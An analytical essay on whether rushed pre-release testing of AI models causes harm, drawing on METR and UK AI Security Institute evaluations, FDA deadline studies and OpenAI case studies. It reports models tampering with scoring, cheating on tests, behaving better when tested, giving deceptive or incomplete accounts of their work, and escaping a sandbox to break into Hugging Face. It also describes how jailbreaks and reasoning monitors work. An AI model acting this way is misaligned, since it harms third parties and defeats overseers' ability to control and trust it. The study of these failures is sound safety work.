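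Researchers can sometimes predict rare behaviour without waiting to see it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each of a limited set of queries was to produce a harmful response. Most queries have a tiny chance of doing so, but the highest chances in a sample follow a fairly regular pattern as the sample grows. The researchers could extend that pattern to forecast the worst cases among up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. A company could use this method to learn much more from a short test. However, the test queries have to resemble the ones people will send after release, and a determined attacker will look for queries unlike those tested.

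More testing may not help if a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better as a result. Bengio and colleagues warned that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release for this reason. In a few of the institute's transcripts, models noticed the test and acted differently. If a model behaved well only because it recognised the tests, running more of them would make testers wrongly confident that it was safe. They would need more realistic tests or a way to examine what happens inside the model.

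So the third premise is true of hazards that testers know how to look for and haven't yet fully explored. It is weakest for hidden misbehaviour, which many people who worry about catastrophe fear most.

### What outside evaluators could not check

Evaluators' own accounts support this distinction. Evaluators mention having access for only a short time, but many of the gaps they list come from limits on what they were allowed to see.

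During its two or three weeks with o3, METR found the model cheating in roughly 1% of its attempts at tasks, according to OpenAI's summary. In one exercise, which involved making code run faster, o3 tampered with the scoring in five of 24 attempts, for example by making the timer record an implausibly short time. METR saw no sign in o3's outputs that it was deliberately underperforming, but said the outputs wouldn't necessarily reveal this. Detecting it reliably would probably require analysing the model's internal reasoning, so another month with the same outputs wouldn't have solved the problem.

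METR had about as long with GPT-5, but this time it could examine the model's reasoning. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* described an automated review of that reasoning which caught many cases of cheating. Better access gave METR a new way to find misbehaviour without a longer testing window. However, some of METR's conclusions depended on the accuracy of OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions.

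The same was true of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from November 2025. METR accepted a list of assurances from OpenAI, including that nobody had trained the model to hide its reasoning and that OpenAI knew of no evidence contradicting METR's main results, but wrote that it had not independently verified them. METR did not assess whether the model might act against its developers' intentions. It also left out the danger of AI systems sabotaging work inside the company, partly because a convincing assessment might need much closer collaboration with the developer. METR couldn't complete an exact comparison between its own testing software and OpenAI's, which it attributed to its infrastructure rather than the deadline.

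The testing window was short again in September 2026. METR (2026) had access to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days before release, half the minimum favoured by the drafters of the European Union's code, and used five tasks to test its capabilities. METR called its evaluation "preliminary" and assessed only whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. It did not try to establish whether the model would behave as intended, or whether Anthropic had complied with its own thresholds. Someone who read only that METR had tested the model might easily assume that it had checked both.

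More access doesn't necessarily produce clear answers. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) drew on a lot of private information. METR wrote that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it as well. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers can't check much of the reasoning behind them.

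Tests can also become too easy. METR summarises a model's abilities by its "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). Running those tasks again would do little to narrow the range, because the upper end is uncertain for lack of harder tasks. METR has since added longer tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still reported that capabilities were getting harder to measure.

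### How long it takes to defeat safeguards

Outsiders have published how long they spent on one kind of testing, attacks on companies' safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute records how long its experts take to find a "universal jailbreak", a technique that gets a model to answer many kinds of request it should refuse. The institute compared two leading models released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert took 10 minutes to defeat the earlier model's safeguards, using a weakness that was already public, and more than seven hours to defeat the later model's, which required a new technique. As of December 2025, the institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

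The time needed to jailbreak a single model can vary a great deal with the type of request. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of the institute's red team, describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Companies have concentrated their defences on a few dangers, so a single figure for how long a model's safeguards last can be misleading.

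More recently, the institute's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to a New York Times story of May 2026 (The Star, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026).

All of these times fit within one working week. If half of such jailbreaks surface within seven hours of expert work, Goel and Okumoto's formula implies that a 40-hour week would reveal about 98% of them. So if a company tested for a week and didn't notice that experts can beat its safeguards, rushed testing is a poor explanation, and the company probably used the wrong people or didn't try very hard.

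After testers find a jailbreak, the company has to fix the weakness, make sure the fix doesn't block legitimate requests, and let the testers attack again. Each round has to wait for the one before it, so a week may be plenty for finding the first jailbreak but far too short for three rounds of repairs.

Better safeguards also make short tests less informative. If the expert time needed to find a jailbreak rose another 40-fold, from seven hours to 280, one person would need seven weeks of full-time work. A tester who gave up after a week would then have learned little about whether a jailbreak existed. The six-hour figure suggests that safeguards against hacking had not improved that much by May 2026, although defences against biological misuse may have.

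These hours don't measure danger directly. The institute points out that a model's willingness to answer doesn't show that its answers are accurate or that a novice could use them. It also expects a novice to take far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack.

### Can automation replace time?

Companies that automate tests, run many at once and start on earlier versions of a model can fairly argue that the number of days spent testing is a poor measure of how much testing they did. The t in Goel and Okumoto's formula stands for effort, so ten testers working independently for a week could find as much as one tester in ten weeks.

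Some good evidence supports the companies' view. METR let GPT-5.1-Codex-Max use up to 32 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) on each attempt at a task, the most it had ever allowed. Going beyond 5 million improved the results only modestly, so for that model and those tasks, a still higher limit would probably have added little. The UK AI Security Institute has also released a tool that keeps running tests whose results are uncertain and stops those whose results are already precise. A company that used it well could finish testing sooner and still learn as much.

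Automation also helps testers attack safeguards. The Star reported that when one model refused a dangerous request, the institute's team used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, more than people could realistically type in a week, until it complied.

Testing also doesn't have to happen just before a launch. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over four weeks. It designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, regardless of release schedules. A company that took part regularly could have a short testing window for each model and still receive a good deal of outside scrutiny. But METR let the companies withdraw silently at any point before they approved the use of their private information, so such an exercise is a weak substitute for testing that a company can't avoid.

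One weakness of automated testing is that cheap tests could miss abilities that an attacker with more money would find. In contrast to METR's result, the institute found in 2026 that raising the limits on computing power changed both the measured capabilities of AI agents and how fast those capabilities appeared to be improving. In separate work on cyberattacks, it found higher success rates with larger budgets. A company can fix this weakness by spending more on computing, without delaying the launch.

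Money helps less when nobody has designed the right test. METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). As of November 2026, models could run huge numbers of tests but were not very good at designing new ones.

New tests take a lot of human work as well. To know how hard a task is, evaluators usually time skilled people doing it. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that getting two people to attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work. That is 80 working weeks for one person, or eight weeks for a team of ten. Evaluators can do this before a model arrives, so it isn't a reason to lengthen every testing window. But if models improve faster than people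 can build tests, starting early won't be enough. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that the organisation is struggling to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

People also need time to understand the results. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reported that all five models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated in the institute's cybersecurity tests, at rates of 7.8% to 14.1%. GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs. An automated scorer that checks only the final answer would count many of these runs as successes. METR uses a monitor to look for cheating but rescores the clear cases by hand, so a test that takes one night to run can take much longer to interpret.

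Starting tests on earlier versions of a model saves time only if those versions resemble the final one, as OpenAI said o3's did. Testers can't find a hazard in an early version if the company introduces it later.

The formula gives a rough estimate of how much testers would find in a week. Suppose automated tests can find half of a model's hazards and do ten weeks of ordinary testing in one, while the other half still need experts working at the ordinary pace. If four weeks of ordinary testing would find half of each kind, then one week finds 82% of the first kind and 16% of the second, or 49% overall. That is three times what a week would find without automation, but only about half of what six months would find.

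The companies' argument that automation can replace testing time is strong for known hazards that can be tested for automatically, but weak for hazards that take new ideas or slow expert work to find. A company could help outsiders judge how far automation has replaced time by publishing the share of its serious findings that came from automated tests.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Drug regulation offers perhaps the best evidence on whether deadlines lead to missed hazards, because officials have reviewed hundreds of drugs on a fixed schedule. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return aims to decide on most applications by set dates. Its target was at first 12 months for a standard application and six for a priority one, and it later cut the standard target to ten.

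In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (New England Journal of Medicine, 2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that the FDA's approvals had begun to bunch in the weeks just before its review deadlines. They then took drugs submitted since January 1993 and compared those approved in the two months before a deadline with those approved at other times. If haste made no difference, the two groups should have had similar safety records once patients were using the drugs.

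The paper estimated that the odds of a company withdrawing a drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high if the FDA had approved it just before a deadline. Drugs in that group were also more likely to receive a "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind. But few drugs are withdrawn, so the estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8. Even if the odds were 5.5 times as high, most of the hurried approvals would not have led to withdrawals. If 2% of the FDA's other approvals did, about 10% of those just before a deadline would.

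FDA staff objected to the study's data and conclusion in a letter to the journal. The authors corrected some of their data and defended the finding, so the figure of 5.5 is an unreliable estimate of the effect's size. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), by Carpenter, Jacqueline Chattopadhyay, Susan Moffitt and Clayton Nall, again found more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts among drugs approved just before a deadline. Using data from the FDA's advisory committees, it suggested that deadlines might do harm by cutting short the discussion at the end of a review.

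Another possible explanation is that the drugs left as a deadline approaches are more dangerous to begin with, because reviewers probably approve straightforward drugs early and take longer over doubtful ones. Drugs approved soon after a deadline are a fairer comparison, since they were probably difficult too and their reviewers took more time. But the FDA could choose which drugs to delay, so this comparison still isn't as good as an experiment.

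In the drug studies, any harm from the deadline would have come from pressure on the final decision, not from a short review. A drug approved in the eleventh month of a 12-month review had received more of the FDA's time than one approved in the sixth. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group was in a similar position with GPT-4o, when the testing team warned that it would have limited time to analyse the results. An AI company could test a model for months and still rush its decision if the most worrying results arrived two days before the launch.

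AI testing differs from drug review in other ways. Drug companies finish their main clinical trials before they apply for approval, so an FDA deadline limits the time for reviewing the evidence, whereas an AI launch date can limit the time for the tests themselves. That could make hurry more harmful in AI. But an AI company can often change a model or its safeguards within days of discovering a problem, while a patient can't undo the effects of a drug. AI models may also behave differently when they are being tested, which drugs don't do. And a withdrawn drug may have hurt only a small number of people, so a link between deadlines and withdrawals is weak evidence about the chance of a catastrophe.

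Researchers could try a similar study on AI by comparing models released on their planned dates with models that companies delayed, and counting the serious problems found in the year after release. They would need the planned dates, which companies rarely publish, and many more launches than the industry has had.

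## Would more careful testing have changed what happened?

AI companies have published detailed reviews of only a handful of launches, so the evidence on whether longer or more careful testing would have prevented harm comes from a few individual cases.

Two things have to go right for better testing to change the outcome. Testers must find a hazard that they would otherwise have missed, and the company must act on what they find. For a hazard that would do its damage after release:

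chance of preventing the harm = chance that testers find the hazard × chance that the company acts on the finding

Suppose better testing raises the chance of finding a hazard from 40% to 80% (these figures are invented). If the company acts on 90% of findings, the chance of preventing the harm rises from 36% to 72%. If it acts on only 10%, the chance rises from 4% to 8%, because most of the extra findings lead to no action.

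More time for testing may also make a company readier to act, because managers will find it harder to dismiss a result that testers have repeated for three weeks than a hunch they hear two days before a launch. A model can do damage while the tests are still running, so the company needs someone watching them, however long they last.

The four best-documented episodes all come from OpenAI. They aren't a fair sample of its launches, since three became known because something went wrong.

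### GPT-4o's powers of persuasion

OpenAI gave its testers about a week to check GPT-4o for catastrophic dangers before the launch in May 2024. That September, the Wall Street Journal's sources put the time at nine days and said that staff had worked 20-hour days without a chance to double-check their results. The first results, based on incomplete data, suggested that the model was safe enough to release. According to the Journal, a further analysis after the launch found that GPT-4o exceeded OpenAI's internal standards for persuasion, meaning the ability to change people's beliefs and lead them into dangerous or illegal behaviour. The team told senior executives and worked on a fix. Some employees said that with more time they could have dealt with the problem before the model's release.

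The same team kept working after the deadline and reportedly found a problem it had missed, which is just what critics of rushed testing warn about.

OpenAI's system card, published a month before the newspaper's story, gave GPT-4o a borderline medium risk rating for persuasion, which was low enough to allow release. The rating came from experiments on political opinions. Articles and chatbot conversations produced by GPT-4o were no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, although they did better in three of 12 comparisons. The model's voice was less persuasive than a human one and was rated low risk.

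The newspaper and OpenAI may have been describing the same result. If testers first rated GPT-4o low and a later analysis raised that rating to just above the threshold for medium, then the model exceeded an internal standard, but not the one that would have stopped the launch. In that case, more time would have changed the rating but not the decision to launch.

It's also possible that the later analysis put the model above medium and the team's fix brought it back down before OpenAI published the card. In that case, more time would have mattered a lot, because OpenAI could have launched the earlier version it had in reserve. The reported fix favours this reading, since a team has less reason to fix a model that is within the rules, but the card favours the first reading, because it describes a score that had only marginally crossed into medium. OpenAI has not published the date and scores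 of the later analysis, which would show which reading is right.

So more time would probably have produced the finding sooner, but it may not have changed the launch. The finding is also weak evidence of catastrophic danger. By OpenAI's own definition, a model rated medium was about as persuasive as an ordinary news article. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers its framework tracks and said it would handle the problem through other policies. A critic could object that OpenAI was changing its standards to suit itself. But one can think GPT-4o's testers should have had time to check their work without thinking its articles could cause mass deaths.

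### The update that flattered its users

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The update had made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. In early May, OpenAI published a review of what had gone wrong, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

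OpenAI had tested the update in several ways before releasing it. Automated tests gave good results, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. Experienced staff also talked to the model, and some of them said its behaviour felt slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and none of OpenAI's pre-launch tests checked for it, although some of the company's researchers were studying related problems.

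OpenAI then chose to go by the good numbers despite its testers' unease, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call."

A longer version of the same trial might well have made the mistake worse. People tend to like being flattered, so another month of user ratings would have given OpenAI more data in favour of the update. The company suspected that user ratings had helped cause the problem, because it had begun using ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons as an extra training signal. This seemed to have weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

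Suppose, again with invented figures, that one update in ten has a serious fault of this kind, and that testers feel something is off with half of the faulty updates and a tenth of the sound ones. Their unease then has a likelihood ratio of 5 and raises the chance of a serious fault from 10% to about 36%. If users like 80% of sound updates and 70% of faulty ones, their approval has a likelihood ratio of 0.875 and lowers that chance only to about 33%. At those figures, the unease of a few experts should have outweighed the approval of thousands of users, who would probably have liked the update whether or not it was faulty.

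More time could still have helped if OpenAI had used it to ask the testers what was bothering them and then build a test for it. Letting volunteers try the update early and report what they thought might also have worked, since users noticed the flattery within days. OpenAI later promised to do this for some updates. But the company could have made a better decision in April without any of this, because its testers had already warned it.

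OpenAI also promised to treat faults such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if it could not measure them precisely and users liked the model. That promise became relevant again in September 2026.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI models got out of their closed environment during a test of hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI said the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

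OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, from which outsiders can reconstruct what its staff noticed and what they decided.

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent (a model working on its own) using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The activity continued |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to a hacking test whose agents were using the message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
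| 5 July | A second alert, after an outage, revealed that agents had taken control of an internal system | OpenAI took the system offline and closed the routes it knew about |
| 7 July | Leaders handling the response had not grasped that the message board existed or why it mattered | The hacking tests resumed |
| 11–13 July | Nothing that OpenAI connected with Hugging Face | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
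| 19 July | Another alert flagged unusual activity | OpenAI began stopping the tests, and traced the break-in to its own models the next day |

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a worried customer to find out whether any of OpenAI's data was affected, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

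Stopping the test on 27 June might not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI shut down the affected system on 5 July, repaired the flaws it had found and restarted the tests two days later. The agents then got out through a different flaw that nobody had known about. A shutdown in June followed by the same sort of repair could easily have ended the same way. The better counterfactual is one in which staff kept the tests stopped until they understood what the agents had been doing on the message board.

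A response in late May might have achieved more. The main model was still in training then, at a time when agents could use the board and reach the internet. OpenAI later found that unauthorised communication between agents had become more common over a training run that contributed to this model. If the company had cut off access to the board and the internet in May, the model might never have learned this behaviour, but nobody has rerun the training to test this.

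OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a summary published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote "should" instead of "could". The post *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* pointed out the difference. By writing "should", OpenAI admitted that it had made a mistake, not only that an earlier response was possible. The dates support "should", at least for 27 June, when responders had already traced the alert to agents using a hidden message board and a route through the company's network.

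Outsiders have checked the decisions of May and June less closely than the break-in itself. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the models' behaviour, but OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, Fortune reported.

#### The request for more monitoring

Two employees had told top executives by email months before the break-in that they worried OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to a September 2026 New York Times report reprinted by DT Next. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures.

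The newspaper's reporters saw the employees' messages, so there is little reason to doubt that the employees gave the warning. It is less clear whether the reporters also saw the executives' reply or only heard about it. The New York Times disclosed in the story that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company took safety concerns seriously and had internal channels for raising them, but also recognised "a need to move faster" on security. As with the stories about GPT-4o and o3, OpenAI's response gave a general assurance and did not deny the reported exchange.

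OpenAI wrote that if its current monitors had been running, they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. These automated monitors read a model's written reasoning and look for signs of trouble. The company already used such monitors on many training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on these tests.

That estimate is probably too favourable to the monitors that OpenAI had in July, because the company had since improved them, partly by using what it learned from the incident to recognise this kind of behaviour. But the agents wrote openly in their reasoning about attacking an outside company, and some of them noted that doing so was unauthorised, so a weaker monitor might have caught that too.

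The omission is also hard to explain as a sensible use of limited resources. OpenAI said it had closely monitored only its "highest risk workloads", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). A test in which very capable models try to hack software, with some of their normal safeguards switched off, would seem to rank among the riskiest.

But an alert prevents a break-in only if somebody acts on it, and nobody stopped the test in response to the alert of 27 June. More alerts of the same kind might not have led anyone to stop it either. OpenAI has since clarified who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

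The new arrangements had an early test on 20 September, when a model in training got onto the internet and reached a public chatbot. Monitors raised the alarm after 15 minutes and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. This was far better than in June, but still slower than expected under the 30-minute rule if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe.

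#### Why a longer testing window would not have helped

OpenAI (2026) described the model that did most of the damage as an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release, so there was no pre-release testing period to extend. The harm came from the testing itself, and running the same test for another month would have given the agents more time to find a way out.

A better-designed test might have helped. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those may have had no solution. They made up about 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. The agents kept looking for ways to cheat on problems they couldn't solve. If OpenAI had removed the tasks that looked impossible, or trained its models to give up on them, the agents would have had much less reason to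 look for answers elsewhere.

OpenAI could also have left more safeguards on. It later found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during this test could fall more than 100-fold when they worked with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. But the company wanted to learn the most that the models could do, and it would have learned less about that with every safeguard in place. Watching the test closely would not have limited what it learned.

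Of the four episodes, this one is the best evidence that haste at an AI company contributed to real damage. If the New York Times' account is right, executives turned down a request for more monitoring because of release dates, and OpenAI now believes monitoring would have raised the alarm in time. But the published account of the emails doesn't show whether the employees asked for the monitors that OpenAI later tested, or which tests they had in mind.

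### The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the limits of its task and for telling users what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose its actions. The model would also carry on with a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that could be unsafe.

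The model had improved by becoming less "lazy", meaning less likely to stop when a task became difficult. Jain described a trade-off between this persistence and staying within limits. The same persistence had kept the agents working on impossible tasks in July.

Testing appears to have worked in this case. Testers found a fault before release and told the people in charge, and the company cancelled the launch. But OpenAI was under unusual pressure when it made the announcement. It had disclosed the September escape only three days earlier, politicians from both main American parties were calling for limits on AI, and leaders of several AI companies were due to meet President Trump the next day. One could reasonably doubt that OpenAI would have made the same decision in June.

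In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) expected some people to dismiss the announcement as a way to make the technology sound powerful. He thought that motive unlikely because investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models and some users were promising to switch to Anthropic. The cancellation also came the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and a company that wanted only publicity could have found a less damaging way to get it.

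Public pressure is a more serious explanation. It can't explain the test results, which OpenAI's own staff produced, but it could explain how the company responded to them. After a scandal, a company can reject a score it would have accepted in a quieter month. Jain spoke of an "extremely high bar", but without the scores and the threshold, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI had changed that bar since July.

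OpenAI's earlier conduct gives some support to each side. In May 2025, more than a year before the Hugging Face incident, it promised to block launches over faults like deception, and in September 2026 it did so. This suggests that it was following a rule it had made before the pressure began. But it had already released GPT-6 Astra, which also behaved worryingly in outside tests. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested that model before its release and found that it carried out unauthorised simulated attacks in 29.2% of runs, which involved planting malicious code in software that other people rely on. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs.

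The comparison isn't exact, because the institute tested GPT-6 Astra without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it suspected it was in a simulation. OpenAI may also have received the results too late to use them. But the results make it harder to believe that the company had always refused to release models that exceed their instructions.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, almost two months after cancelling its predecessor, GPT-6.1, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) rated the new model similar to GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended. But GPT-6.2 Astra was "more likely to omit known obstacles" when it reported on its work, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1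 partly for a similar fault.

OpenAI may have wanted each new model to behave about as well overall as the last one it had released. That would explain why GPT-6.1, which was clearly worse, failed, while GPT-6.2, which was about the same overall but worse in one respect, passed. This is a guess from three models, and OpenAI may have used a stricter test. If it is right, the strictness of the standard depends on how well the last released model behaved.

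The decision was a sacrifice for OpenAI, but not an enormous one. If it had launched GPT-6.1 in October, its customers would have had that model between 17 and 47 days before they got GPT-6.2. Accepting a delay of a few weeks shows that a company will sometimes put safety ahead of a launch date, but not what it would do if the fault took a year to fix or a competitor were about to overtake it.

The cancellation is therefore some evidence that OpenAI will act on bad results, especially while people are watching. It is almost no evidence on whether longer tests find more problems, because OpenAI has not said how long its testers had with GPT-6.1 or when they noticed the faults. No one can know what the model would have done after release. The public also can't compare this decision with earlier ones, because OpenAI had less reason to announce cancellations before July 2026 and may have shelved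 other models quietly.

Jackson gave OpenAI credit for the decision but argued that no private company should make it. A government regulator with the power to block a release would make the outcome depend less on how much pressure the company was under at the time, but the regulator would still need tests that find the faults.

### Time, monitoring and willingness to act

| Episode | Was testing time the problem? | Did staff have a warning in time? | Did OpenAI act on it? |
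|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Probably | Reportedly not until after launch | It reportedly worked on a fix |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | No | Yes, though a vague one | Not until users complained |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | No | Yes, from late May | Too late, and without understanding the cause |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Unknown | Yes | Yes |

More time would clearly have helped only with GPT-4o in 2024, which also had the least alarming fault. In April 2025 OpenAI gave its testers' judgement too little weight. In the summer of 2026 it failed to monitor a dangerous test, and the staff who did receive warnings let the work continue or restarted it too soon. Longer testing helps when testers are still finding problems, and monitoring helps when a model can do harm during a test, but neither is much use unless someone has the authority to stop the work and is willing to do so.

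Hurry can still cause all three. A company racing to meet a date may shorten its tests, refuse to spend time on monitoring, and talk itself into ignoring a bad result. The executives' reported reply to the two employees is an example of refusing to spend time on monitoring. So a reported one-week testing period may be a symptom of a wider problem, even when the short testing itself did no harm. But the length of testing can't show whether that problem exists. OpenAI could have tested every model for two months and still made the decisions it made in April 2025 and on 27 June 2026.

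## What the absence of a catastrophe shows

The fourth premise of the argument from rushed testing to danger is that missed hazards lead to severe harm. Sceptics reply that none has so far. No AI model has caused a catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of many deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars.

### The sceptics' case

OpenAI's staff were complaining about hurried tests by the middle of 2024. Companies have released dozens of models since then, most of them more capable than their predecessors, and more than a billion people now use AI. Bengio and colleagues reported that criminals and groups linked to governments use it in real cyberattacks. If hurried tests had missed hazards that could kill thousands of people, somebody would probably have triggered one by now. A sceptic can add that people who predict disaster should lose some confidence with each year that passes without one,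 since otherwise no evidence could count against their prediction.

Several prominent people dismiss the danger, though not all for this reason. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, called warnings about human extinction "doomsday narratives", and David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, said they were "becoming a panic", according to CBS News. In Mounk's *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, Kaplan, an entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, called extinction by AI "a made-up risk" that people worry about mainly because of science fiction, and compared it to the risk of aliens landing tomorrow.

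Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a more developed argument. Both contributed to Bengio and colleagues' report, so they know the case for alarm well. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they compared AI to electricity and the internet and described it as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of". They argued that people and organisations take a long time to adopt a new technology, which leaves time to notice problems and respond. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they added that normal "doesn't mean mundane or predictable".

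Narayanan and Kapoor have kept to this view in 2026. Their list of essays, *At a glance*, includes one from May on whether AI's risks require extraordinary government intervention, subtitled "Let's not skip the hard work of AI governance". In August they argued from two case studies that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. Narayanan still called AI "a technology to be taken seriously" in an interview with Persuasion (2026).

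If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the lack of a catastrophe isn't luck, and it should continue. But in a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan said the framework was correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity". Past releases can't show whether a discontinuity is coming.

### What 60 clean releases rule out

The 3/n limit that testers can put on the rate of rare misbehaviour after n clean runs also applies to the risk of catastrophe per release after n releases without one. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, where p is the risk per release. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n.

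If companies have made, as a round number, 60 major releases without a catastrophe, the bound is 3/60, or 5% per release. If the risk were that high, the probability of at least one catastrophe in another 60 releases would be 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%.

The true risk could be far below the bound. The table shows how well 60 clean releases distinguish between levels of risk.

| Risk per release | Chance of 60 clean releases | Chance of a catastrophe in the next 60 |
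|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | 99.8% |
| 5% | 5% | 95% |
| 1% | 55% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 94% | 6% |

So the sceptics can almost completely rule out a 10% risk of catastrophe per release, and anyone who believed that figure in 2024 should have changed their mind. But a reader who started out thinking that 1% and 0.1% were equally likely should now give 0.1% only a 63% chance of being right. A 1% risk per release would mean a 45% chance of catastrophe over the next 60 releases, which few people would accept.

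Counting users instead of releases doesn't make the absence of a catastrophe more reassuring. With a billion users and no catastrophe, the bound falls to three in a billion per user, but at that rate there would still be about a 95% chance of at least one catastrophe among the next billion users. Whatever the unit, the rule leaves open a 95% chance of an event over the same amount of use again. If use is growing, that amount will also take less time to reach than it did before.

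Past releases also had protections. Bengio and colleagues noted that several companies added safeguards to their 2025 models after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists from using Claude in ways that could support the development of such weapons, CBS News reported. Nobody knows whether these measures prevented a disaster. But sceptics can't cite the absence of one to show that careful testing is unnecessary, because tests prompted some of the safeguards.

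### If each model is riskier than the last

The rule of three assumes that the risk stays the same from one trial to the next. That's reasonable for a factory making identical parts, but AI companies release new models because they can do more than the old ones.

OpenAI said in April 2025 that its models' own limitations made them safe to release. If this was true across the industry, the early models could not have caused a catastrophe however badly they were tested, so their clean record is no evidence about models that could. If only the last 15 of the 60 releases were capable enough to be dangerous, the bound rises to 3/15, or 20%.

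A steady increase in risk has a similar effect. Suppose the risk per release doubles every ten releases, and call the total risk of the first ten one unit. The six groups of ten then have risks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 units, or 63 in total, while the next ten releases alone have 64. At the upper bound, the chance of a catastrophe is therefore about 95% over the next ten releases instead of the next 60, and about 20% for the very next release.

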